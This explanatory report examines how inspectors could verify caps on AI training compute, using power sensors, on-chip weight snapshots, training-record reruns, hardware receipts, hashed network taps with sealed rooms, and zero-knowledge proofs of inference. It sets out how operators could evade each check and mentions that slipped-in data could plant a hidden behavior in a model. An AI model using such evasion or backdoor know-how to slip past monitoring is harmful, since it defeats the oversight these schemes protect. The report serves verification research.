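Inspectors can combine chip-hours with sensor measurements to put an upper bound on the compute used for training. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 H100s for a year, using only 16-bit arithmetic. At their peak rate the chips could perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so chip-hours alone cannot show that the operator kept to a cap of 10^26. If sensors establish that the chips spent no more than a quarter of their time on training, the upper bound falls to 7.8 × 10^25, which is under the cap. The inspector can establish this without learning which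 models the operator trained or how large they were. The bound holds only if the sensors are accurate and everything the cap is meant to count looks like training in their measurements.

### The problem of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning puts that assumption in doubt. The model generates answers and then learns from their scores, but only the learning involves gradient updates. Generating the answers is inference, and according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, it takes longer than the gradient step.

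Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed reinforcement learning on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Generating answers took 49% of the time in each training step, and 58% when they lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation uses 70% of computing resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens.

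The two kinds of work may run on different chips. *ReFlow* (2026) describes a growing practice in which one group of chips generates answers while another updates the weights. A sensor on the first group would correctly detect inference, but an inspector who counted only the second group could miss more than half of the chip-hours that went into the model.

The gap may be smaller when measured in operations, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory while they generate text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer trains once on everything the model generates, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations, excluding scoring. If the developer generates ten answers for every one used in training, generation accounts for about three quarters, and an inspector who counted only the updates would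 count less than a quarter of the total.

One response is to change what the cap counts. A rule could set a separate, lower limit for post-training, as one of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare does. It could also assume a fixed amount of generation for every hour of updates, just as an inspector might assume a ceiling on utilization. An operator who generated more than that would still gain uncounted computation, so the parties would need to revise the figure as methods change.

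Inspectors could also look at network traffic. *Jet-RL* (2026) explains that in standard reinforcement learning, the system has to send the new weights to the generating chips after each step. For a model with 32 billion parameters in a 16-bit format, each transfer is 64 gigabytes. Chips that serve customers can load a model once and keep using it, so repeated transfers of that size would suggest that the supposed inference is part of a training run.

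An inspector can measure this traffic without reading it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin counted the bytes passing between two machines with two chips each. Ordinary training sent about a gigabyte a second, roughly 100,000 times as much as inference, which sent about 10 kilobytes. They did not test reinforcement learning, which needs much less communication than ordinary training, so its difference from inference would probably be smaller.

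The hardest case is when the weight updates run on chips that inspectors don't know about. *Can Governments Quickly and Cheaply Slow AI Training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that an operator might then continue reinforcement learning at close to normal efficiency, using monitored chips for generation. According to the post, existing prototypes for checking inference would probably not prevent this.

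The post proposes three stronger checks, any of which would probably make such training impractical with current algorithms. Inspectors could confirm that declared inference accounts for more than 95% of the computation on monitored chips, erase the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs so accurately that almost no other data could leave the site. When the post appeared, nobody had demonstrated any of these at the required level. The author later added that recomputing outputs and accounting for the chips' memory both seemed workable.

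Compute accounting is a different task from detecting training, and accounting for 95% of the computation would be a demanding form of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors compute accounting because training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, which makes them hard to tell apart at the chip level. Compute accounting requires more disclosure, since the operator has to say which models ran and how much text they processed. Electrical sensors are therefore most convincing as a check on pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they can show where the updates happen, but the inspector needs other records to count the rest of the computation.

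### What a raw trace could reveal

An inspector may have to collect a lot of data to learn one fact. Each of Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second traces contains about 50 million readings, and their classifier labels the whole trace as training, inference or neither. The studies differ widely in how much data they record.

| Study | Position of the sensor | Readings per second | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
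| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 1 from each of nine sensors | Probably training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one chip | About 10 million | Probably training |
| Kimpson | Power cables of one chip | About 200,000 | Undeclared work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power supply of a simulated facility | 20, though 2 were enough | A rhythm like that of training |

Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its weights. Other researchers reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active. Rahman and Tajdari mention an attack that recovered a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cables, where Gargiulo and Kulp also placed their probe. These attacks used different equipment and conditions, so they don't show that the new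 recordings would reveal a leading company's secrets. But an operator would have good reason to worry about handing over raw traces.

Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving because it does not access the weights, training data or code. The sensors don't read any of these directly, but somebody might still infer private information from the readings. Less frequent measurements should carry less risk, and Gargiulo and Kulp's test with fewer readings suggests that inspectors could discard most of the detail and lose little accuracy. Two readings a second from a building with 100,000 chips could hardly reveal a user's prompt, though they could still show a competitor when a company started a large training run.

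The probe's owner would normally hold the trace, and in Kimpson's design the inspector owns the probe. The parties could instead install a sealed device that classifies each trace on site, reports only the label and deletes the rest, much as some devices for nuclear inspections show only an agreed result. Deletion would protect the operator, but in a dispute the deleted trace might have been the only evidence that the alarm was false. As a compromise, the parties could keep each trace for a few weeks, encrypted so that it could be opened only with both sides' consent. Kimpson's method would also need its recordings of permitted work for as long as monitoring continued, and those would require the same protection.

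## Records kept on the chip and checked later

Electrical sensors can show that a chip was training a model, but not which run the chip was part of or how large that run became. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips keep a record of the model in a form that inspectors can check without reading it. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Much of the later research on verifying training builds on this plan.

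The plan depends on hashes, which are short numbers that a standard calculation produces from files of any size. Any change to a file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the file. A developer can therefore hand over a hash without revealing the file, but cannot substitute a different file later.

### From a chip's memory to a verdict

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. In Shavit's plan, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days. It then copies the weights to the developer's storage and saves a hash of the copy where only the firmware can write. The moments have to be random because a developer who could predict them could load false weights just beforehand.

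The developer keeps a training record for each run. It contains the code and settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The inspector receives only hashes of this material.

Inspectors then pick chips at random from a register of all the chips the operator owns. They can visit the data center, or the operator can remove the storage and send the chips to a neutral site. For each hash of model weights inspectors find on a chip, the developer has to name the training run it came from. A small cluster that both sides trust then checks whether that run could have produced those weights.

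| Step | What the inspector learns | What stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The chip saves a snapshot | Nothing yet | The weights |
| The developer records the run | Hashes of the record, and perhaps how far the weights moved between saved copies | Data, code and weights |
| The inspector checks sampled chips | Serial numbers, saved hashes and any signs of tampering | Everything in storage |
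| The trusted cluster tests the record | Pass or fail | The contents of the record |
| The cluster applies the cap | Whether the run stayed below it | The exact total, if the test gives only a yes or no |

A hash does not show the size of the run it came from, so developers would need records even for runs far below the cap. Shavit leaves open how someone could prove with less work that a chip took part only in a small run.

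Other users of the same chips, such as climate researchers, are a harder problem because firmware cannot easily tell a climate simulation from a model in training. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips, but the scheme then provides no evidence of what those chips are doing. Electrical sensors might help, since they only need to show that an exempt chip is not training a model.

### How many chips an inspector must check

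A single chip with evidence of a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so inspectors can check a sample. The size of the sample depends on the chance, q, that a randomly chosen chip carries such evidence. This is the share of the operator's chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot:

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

If inspectors check n chips, the chance that they miss the run every time is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to the risk of failure they will accept, 1 − p, gives the number of checks they need over the length of the run:

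n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Shavit's own formula gives the number for each inspection period, which is n × M / T.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Operations that make a run "large" | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| a | Operations one chip can perform per day | 8.64 × 10^19, about the peak of an H100 |
| T | Length of the run in days | 365 |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
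| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| M | Days in an inspection period | 30 |
| p | Chance of catching the run | 90% |

The operator needs at least 314 H100s, or 0.31% of its chips, to perform 9.9 × 10^24 operations within a year. After 30 days, about 95% of those chips would have saved a snapshot, so q is about 0.3%. Inspectors therefore need to check 771 chips over the year, or about 63 every 30 days.

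The example assumes the chips always work at their peak rate, which favors the cheater. At 40% utilization, the run would need 2.5 times as many chips, and about 310 checks would be enough.

However, the 90% chance applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from the first 9.9 × 10^24 operations does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. The formula therefore counts only snapshots from an equally long second stage. Inspectors who want to catch smaller violations can set H at half the cap, but they would then need about twice as many checks and would have to question some developers who had complied.

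### A lower cap needs more inspectors

A larger run uses more chip-hours, so a random check is more likely to find a chip that took part. The number of checks needed is almost inversely proportional to the size of the run, so a cap a hundred times lower needs about a hundred times as many.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP across ten million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. The table's worldwide figures use the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier, that the world now has about 20 million leading AI chips. The table keeps Shavit's other assumptions, that each chip is three times as fast as an H100 and that an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

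| Threshold (H) | Yearly checks, one operator with 100,000 H100s | Yearly checks, worldwide | Inspectors, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 75 | 46,000 | 46 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 760 | 460,000 | 460 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 7,600 | 4.6 million | 4,600 |

A small office could enforce the highest of these limits, but enforcing the lowest would take more than sixteen times as many inspectors as the nuclear agency had. These figures depend on the register being complete.

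A cheating operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip then goes through more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if training takes a hundred times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. Dividing the run among several companies works better, since each contributes a smaller share of its chips. Inspectors would have to sample all the companies' chips as one pool, so the worldwide numbers matter even when inspectors suspect only one country.

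### Checking a training record without reading it

The hash on a chip shows only that particular weights were in its memory. To confirm that they came from the declared run, somebody has to repeat part of the training. Each update depends on the previous weights, the next batch of data and the code, so the computer that repeats the training needs all three.

The trusted cluster repeats only a few stretches of training between saved copies of the weights, because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. It trains from the copy at the start of each stretch and compares the result with the copy at the end. The two match only approximately, because tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic accumulate.

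The cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage. The developer loads the real data, code and weights into it, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes the inspector already holds. It then reruns the chosen stretches of training and reports whether the record passed. Since the record also gives the model's size and the amount of training data, the cluster can calculate the total number of operations and compare it with the cap. Keeping such clusters running may be difficult, because they need chips similar to those of every developer they check.

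A dishonest developer might invent a training record that leads to the weights on the chip. The crudest way is to claim that those weights were random starting values and that no training had taken place. A developer could also present one long run as several short ones. Shavit would block both tricks by requiring every run to start from random weights that a public formula generates from a short seed. A developer who continued training an existing model would presumably have to attach that model's record. Developers could also hash their data and settings before training begins, which would prevent them from tailoring either to the snapshots afterwards. Shavit did not prove that these rules would stop every false record.

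### What later research found

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a test that takes less computation than repeating the training. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts it better than similar text it was not trained on. They measured this effect in the language model GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and in open models with up to a billion parameters. The effect was strongest in the first copy of the weights saved after training on the text, and then faded. A checker can therefore test whether each saved copy does unusually well on the data listed for it in the record.

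Checking 1% of the data in this way takes about 1.3% of the original training compute. The test detected simulated records that joined two separate runs, contained invented copies of the weights, or overstated how much data the model had trained on. Overstating the data matters under a compute cap because a developer could make a permitted run look larger than it was and use the spare chip-hours for a hidden one.

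The test cannot detect data that the developer left out of the record, because the checker doesn't know what to test for. The checker would find the extra data by repeating the stretch of training that used it, but could miss a modest addition to a few stretches. This is a serious weakness if the rule concerns the content of the data, since a developer could use a small addition to plant a hidden behavior in the model. It matters less under a compute cap, because exceeding the cap by much requires a lot of extra training, which either affects many stretches or changes the weights conspicuously in a few.

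Reinforcement learning is a problem here too, because Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to fix all the data in advance. They also assume the checker may see the data and weights, so confidentiality would still depend on something like a trusted cluster.

In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that making chips log their weights would take one to five years. Baker and colleagues listed a related unsolved problem, which is how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

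The software in Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) keeps a much finer record, logging every update with a hash of the data and a compact summary of the weights before and after. During training, it also repeats a random 1% of the updates on the developer's own machines, and a cheater does not know in advance which ones. If each repeat of a false update exposes it, a developer who makes 300 false updates has a 5% chance of escaping detection.

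In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the software detected nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap enough data to affect the model. The 2023 memorization test did not reliably detect added data in the same comparison. A complete list of updates would suit a compute cap well because it includes all training in the count.

However, the software made training up to 19% slower, and Shavit had warned that developers would accept a 1% cost much more readily than a 20% cost. The largest model tested was about 200 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Liu and Sharma built the system to make academic research easier to reproduce, and it relies on disguised software that they assume the developer cannot copy or alter. That assumption may be reasonable among researchers, but a government trying to evade a treaty would have far more resources to break the software.

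Other work from 2026 addresses narrower problems. *OVIG* (2026) measures how much honestly reported results differ when a computation is rerun on different hardware, and treats only larger differences as suspicious. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the trusted cluster, but *OVIG* says they still require too much computation for routine training of large models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves facts about a finished model's weights but does not cover the training steps.

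### Hardware that reports only chosen figures

Hardware could also count operations as they happen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the guarantee processor mentioned earlier, which would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. The processor would issue signed receipts stating how many operations went into each result. If three chips contributed to a set of weights, their guarantee processors could add up the receipts and certify only that producing the weights took less than a given number of FLOP.

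Receipts could also set an upper limit on the amount of training data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests determining the number of parameters with software that makes developers enter the model's dimensions before training.

Counting operations across many chips is difficult because the chips pass results back and forth. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's design, every message therefore carries a list of the chips that contributed and the highest count for each, so the receiving chip can avoid counting the same work twice. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which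 is small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

Even this count requires some check on the content of the data. An operator could train a model up to the limit, copy out the results and bring them back disguised as training data for a "new" run whose counter starts at zero. One defense is for an auditor to examine samples of incoming data and confirm that people produced it, but the auditor then sees part of the data. The other is to accept only data whose hash has been on record for some months. If every run had to stop at 10^26 FLOP and new data had to wait three months, an operator would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27. The delay keeps the data private but prevents developers from using much recent material.

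The count could also miss operations whose results never reach the other chips, such as failed attempts at a reasoning problem. It would therefore solve only part of the problem of counting the operations used in reinforcement learning.

Shavit's snapshots are simpler to build, according to Petrie and Aarne, but they could reveal more if people audit the logs by hand. An operator might keep the logs locked and open them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder. Regulators could also receive the logs after a delay, when the secrets in them had lost some of their value.

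### What exists and what is still a design

Some of the necessary technology is already common. Developers save copies of the weights during large runs, and Baker and colleagues describe some versions of the required on-chip security features as commonplace. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that NVIDIA offered an early version of confidential computing, which protects data on the chip and can provide evidence of what software is running. It worked within one server but not across several, and NVIDIA did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing signed training records based on such features. A prototype guarantee device could measure a chip's power use.

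The automatic count across thousands of sealed chips existed only as a design. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would displace other chips in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. If work began in April 2025, that would be between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding the hardware to existing servers, for example by replacing their network cards, could be faster but might be easier to bypass.

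Rival states would also have to trust the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that states agree on a design, oversee the factories, register the chips and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If somebody had compromised 1,000 devices, testing one in every 1,000 would give a 63% chance of finding at least one. There is still an open practical question about who should hold the keys that sign the chips' firmware, since the holder could approve a version that miscounts.

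A compute cap can tolerate imperfect hardware better than some other rules can. A thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model, but an operator secretly training past 10^26 FLOP within a year would have to compromise more than 3,000 H100s, even if they ran at their peak rate throughout.

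## Hashed network records and proofs that reveal only an answer

Chips with built-in guarantees are still years away, and rival states would have to trust whoever made them. Inspectors could instead use records of what enters and leaves the servers over the network, which works with existing chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, describes how two hostile governments could do this without seeing each other's secrets. The operator keeps the records, the inspector holds only their hashes, and computers in a sealed room check a random sample. The system has not been built, though engineers could in principle build it from off-the-shelf parts.

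### One record from capture to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question. The question travels along an optical fiber to a group of servers, perhaps with a few hundred AI chips, whose only links to the outside are monitored. A splitter in the fiber, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, sends a copy of the light to a recording device called a tap. The tap cannot distinguish the question from the file transfers, maintenance and other customers' traffic in the same stream of bytes. It turns each group of data packets into a hash.

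The hash goes to both the inspector and the operator. The operator calculates the same hash from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the inspector's tap has sent nothing else. Because the timing of the hash could also carry information, the operator passes it through its own relay, which can send it on at a random moment. The inspector's device receives a copy back and confirms that the relay did not change it.

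The operator stores the original data and a list of what each stretch of hashes covers. At this point the inspector has only a series of numbers, which don't show whether the customer asked for a poem or a tax calculation. The operator may also share general labels, such as "file download", so that inspectors can choose which kind of record to check.

At any later time, the inspector can pick hashes at random. The operator must then load the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data center, together with the model's weights and the settings needed to repeat the calculation, including the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. These settings matter because chips round their results slightly differently depending on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya argues that another computer with these settings can reproduce the original output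 exactly, and has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters.

The room holds at least three small clusters of computers, including one that the operator trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster confirms that the data match the hash, reassembles the customer's question and runs the model again. Agreed software then tests whether the record breaks a rule. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree on it. If nothing is wrong, the result may be only the hashes that the inspector asked about.

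An operator that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the clusters rerun the model and get a different answer, the operator may have described the work falsely, or a technical fault may have occurred. If the clusters disagree with each other, the room releases nothing. In either case the parties would need to investigate, under rules that Cankaya leaves them to settle.

| Person or device | What they can see |
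|---|---|
| Tap | All traffic entering and leaving the monitored servers |
| Operator | Its own records and everything that goes to the inspector |
| Clusters in the sealed room | The sampled records, the weights and the settings |
| Inspector | Hashes, their arrival times, any general labels and the final result |

### Reading the content without telling the inspector

The clusters in the room read everything, but how much the inspector learns depends on the output the parties agree on, so the same room could be used to check very different rules. Under a compute cap, the output could show whether the sampled work was training or inference, and whether it took as many operations as the operator declared. Cankaya suggests that rerunning the work could also show how fully the chips were occupied, which would help with compute accounting.

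To check compliance with a rule about banned uses, the software would have to judge what a conversation was for. An AI model could read it instead of a person. Cankaya cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error.

Still, the inspector's own hardware would process the operator's weights and customer data, which creates a risk that an electricity meter does not. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room would need much stricter protection than the rest of the data center, which is practical because it might contain only three racks of servers.

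The room can also run new software on old records. This helps inspectors find violations that earlier software missed, but it could also let them ask questions unrelated to the original agreement. If the agreement contains only a compute cap, the operator would be storing its customers' conversations so that inspectors could count operations. One safeguard is to let the room run only programs that both sides have signed, which would give the operator a veto over new questions.

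### Whether totals are too coarse

Cankaya collects such detailed evidence because Cankaya thinks that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or the share of compute that goes to training, would not be enough to catch covert AI development or deployment. Cankaya makes this argument about four example rules for an agreement between rival states. None of them is a compute cap, so the table adds one for comparison.

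| Rule | Would an accurate training total settle it? | What a device would have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Models must reason in a form that people can follow | No | The model's design and samples of its reasoning |
| Developers must report every AI system and submit hashes of its saved versions | No | Whether the weights in use match a reported hash |
| Only approved models may run | No | Which weights produced each output |
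| Nobody may use AI for banned purposes, such as fraud | No | Prompts and outputs |
| Training must stay below a set number of operations | Yes | Whether the total leaves any training out |

Cankaya is right about the first four rules. A developer could train an unapproved model with very little compute, or use an approved one for fraud without training anything. But a plain cap limits the total itself, so the total cannot be too coarse. The remaining difficulty is establishing that the operator's total is true and complete.

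Totals alone may not be enough to show whether an operator has obeyed a compute cap. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s, which at their 16-bit peak could perform 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The operator declares 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training, half of a 10^26 cap, and says that everything else was inference. The declared training is less than 2% of what the chips could have done, and an inspector who has only these totals cannot tell whether the rest included a second, forbidden run.

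Inspectors need more detailed evidence only when an operator's capacity is well above the cap, and even then electrical sensors might supply some of it without recording anyone's conversations.

Network records would be most useful for reinforcement learning, where sensors can't distinguish generating answers for training from ordinary inference. If the operator has to account for the text leaving each group of servers, the records should show whether that text went to customers or to a training system. The inspector would need to learn only how many operations to count toward the cap.

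The design is less developed for training than for inference. A chatbot's questions and answers use little bandwidth, so taps can record them at the edge of a small group of servers. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data, so inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one monitored unit or sample the fast links inside it. Cankaya leaves open whether simple optical splitters would work at those speeds.

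### How much a clean sample rules out

The clusters in the room check only a random sample of the records. As with the sampling of chips, the chance that n checks all miss a violation is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the share of records that break the rules. To find the largest share that would still have a 5% chance of escaping notice, set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

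p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 checks without a violation, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records break the rules. This holds whether there are a million records or ten billion.

Cankaya applies the formula to a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. Here, chips produce cryptographic proofs about the sampled requests instead of rerunning them in a sealed room. One chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, so 100 chips produce nearly 11,000. If every proof succeeds, violations make up less than 0.028% of that day's requests.

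If requests are proportional to compute, 0.028% of the fleet equals about 56 chips. In a year, 56 H100s could perform at most 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 7 × 10^23 at 40% utilization. Even the peak figure is less than 2% of a 10^26 cap, so the sample is more than sufficient for that cap. But the 56 chips could exceed a 10^24 cap within a year if they ran close to their peak.

Repeating the audit every day gives a much tighter limit. An operator who misused 56 chips' worth of capacity every day would have a 5% chance of passing each audit and a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing three in a row. A year of clean audits would limit the average violation to less than a fifth of one chip.

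The size of the fleet matters for a compute cap, though, because the formula limits violations as a share of the records, while the cap is a fixed number of operations. With ten times as many chips, 0.028% of the records is the equivalent of about 560 chips instead of 56. For all of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips, it would be about 5,600, which could perform 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at the H100's peak rate. Inspectors would need more checks for a larger fleet, as they would when sampling chips.

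Requests also differ in size. If each forbidden job used a hundred times as much compute as an average request, 0.028% of the requests could account for 2.8% of the compute. In the fleet of 200,000, that is again about 5,600 chips. Inspectors could avoid this problem by making each record's chance of selection proportional to the compute its request used.

The formula assumes no failed checks. One unexplained failure among the 11,000 checks raises the 95% limit from 0.028% to 0.044%. Accidental failures therefore have to be very rare, or the parties need a reliable way to explain them.

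### Proofs instead of a sealed room

Cankaya sees the sealed room as a first plan that zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and physicists have adapted the idea for inspecting nuclear warheads. With such a proof, the inspector's machines would not have to handle the operator's weights or its customers' data.

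The operator of an AI model first publishes a commitment, which, much like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. The operator then runs the model and proves that those weights produce a certain output from a certain prompt. This proof is possible because all the model's arithmetic can be written as equations. The operator commits to the intermediate results and proves that they satisfy the equations.

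Checking every equation would take as long as running the model, so many systems turn the intermediate results into polynomials, such as x² + 3x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at d points at most. If the operator has changed even one result, a test at a random point will almost certainly expose the difference, if there are enough points to choose from. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, draws the points for the main part of its proof from about 2^124 possibilities. Zero-knowledge systems also mix random numbers into the data so the values the checker sees do not reveal the weights.

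Cankaya's example uses zkLLM, which can prove outputs of models with up to 13 billion parameters. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100, an older data-center chip, to prove one pass through 2,048 tokens. Running at half its peak rate, the same chip could do that pass without a proof in about a third of a second, so the proof took over 2,000 times as long.

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a much faster system called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of this kind could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The company tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports that one H100 takes about 39 minutes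 to commit to the weights and can then process 24 requests of 1,024 tokens in under four minutes.

FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally, according to Anthropic figures reported in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives more detailed figures of about 72 times across the test runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The baseline is the time the model needs to read a text, which is usually shorter than the time it needs to write one.

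At that rate, nobody could prove everything, because a fleet of 200,000 chips would need another 14 to 19 million to do it, nearly as many as exist in the world. Proving only a sample would take very few chips. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could produce more than 9,000 proofs a day, so two could replace the 100 chips in Cankaya's example. This estimate applies to short texts and a model of this size, and it treats the two systems' proofs as equivalent, although FlashProve's normally cover less.

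### What FlashProve proves and what remains visible

According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks a single token by default. It shows that after a given text of up to 1,024 tokens, the committed model would produce a certain token next. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. Neither setting shows that the reply is complete, and neither covers the random sampling among likely words that chatbots often use.

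The proof also covers a slightly different model from the one companies normally run, because FlashProve works with whole numbers, while AI chips usually work with rounded fractions. In tests on two sets of text, the whole-number model's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's in 6.8% and 9.4% of cases. If an honest operator served the 16-bit model and inspectors required an exact match, between 700 and 1,000 of the 11,000 daily checks would fail. To avoid this, operators would have to serve the whole-number version to customers too, or inspectors would have to accept an approximate match.

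*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a separate project by an independent researcher, is meant to avoid this problem. The operator runs the model as usual and later proves that randomly chosen steps were correct to within normal rounding error. A step's chance of being chosen is proportional to the computation it uses, which also suits a compute cap. Song aims for less than one false failure per million responses. At 11,000 checks a day, that would be about one every three months, few enough for people to investigate each one.

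FlashProve hides the weights, but it is designed for customers to check, and they already know the prompt and the reply. An inspector normally shouldn't see either, so the operator would need to prove a statement about the hash of a conversation, for example that the hidden text came from an approved model.

Other information can leak too. Cankaya notes that standard systems such as zkLLM require the operator to publish the model's architecture, including the number of layers. Song's design is meant to hide the architecture and any hidden instructions and reasoning, but the length of the hidden reasoning remains visible if the provider already reports it to customers. Song also notes that an operator's occasional failures to produce a proof can reveal something about the hidden calculation.

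Some proofs of inference aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, and at Cankaya's rate inspectors would collect that many in two days. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

The software may also not do what its designers intended. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to verify FlashProve's central security properties, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code agree in every detail. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified, although an inspector depends mainly on the program that checks them. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

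### Why proofs cannot account for undeclared work

Even a perfect proof covers only the computation the operator chose to declare. Song explains that the guarantee is about the provider having a valid record of the calculation, "not about which GPU executed what". The inspector learns that a certain model gives a certain answer, but not what the other chips in the building were doing or what the same chip did a minute later.

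Suppose an operator with 10,000 H100s answers a billion requests a day and proves every answer. If each request has 1,024 tokens and the model uses 17 billion parameters per token, the day's work comes to about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP. At 40% utilization, the chips could perform nearly ten times as much. The remainder would be enough to pass a 10^26 cap in under eleven months, and all the billion daily proofs would still be valid. (Inference often runs at lower utilization, so the requests might occupy more of the chips' time than this suggests.)

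Razzaq says regulators could use FlashProve to confirm that hardware is serving inference. That would require the proven inference to account for nearly all of the hardware's capacity. The Alignment Forum post mentioned earlier sets the threshold at more than 95% of the computation. Regulators would need to know how many chips there are, how fast they can run and how much proven work each one did.

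A proof about training has the same limitation. With *zkLLMPoT*, an auditor can confirm that a hidden model reaches a stated score on a public set of texts. Two developers could reach the same score with very different amounts of compute, so the auditor cannot tell from the score how many operations either used. Even a proof of the exact number of operations in one run would not rule out another run by the same developer.

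Taps help because they record all traffic that crosses the boundary of the monitored servers, including traffic the operator would rather omit. The operator has to explain every hash the inspector picks and cannot substitute a more convenient record. But training can continue inside the boundary for a long time with little outside communication, so Cankaya adds resource accounting and, optionally, memory checks. In a memory check, the inspector's device requests random pieces of the data that a server is supposed to be holding and times the response. If the declared data fill the memory, there is no room for another model.

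None of these methods reveals a data center that the inspectors don't know about.

### A data center that both sides verify

Cankaya's design adds monitoring to buildings that one side built and controls. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative have also considered a data center that both sides would verify jointly. The initiative has published a design for network taps in which processors check the same hashes without relying on each other's results.

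A joint site would be easier to inspect than a converted one because both sides could examine the cables, power supply and servers before any secret data arrived. Cankaya leaves the secure installation of equipment in existing buildings as an unsolved problem. An agreement might require all training runs above a certain size to take place at joint sites. Inspectors could then count the operations there and would need to establish only that other data centers were not doing large-scale training. Electrical sensors might be enough for that.

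The main disadvantage is that competitors would have to bring their most valuable secrets to a building they did not fully control. A compromise would be to share only the sealed room and leave the ordinary servers where they are. Cankaya argues that a few shared rooms would be easier to guard than one in every data center, but that sensitive data would have to travel to them, whereas with a room on site even encrypted copies never need to leave the operator's building.

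## The EU AI Act's compute threshold and its limit on what authorities may request

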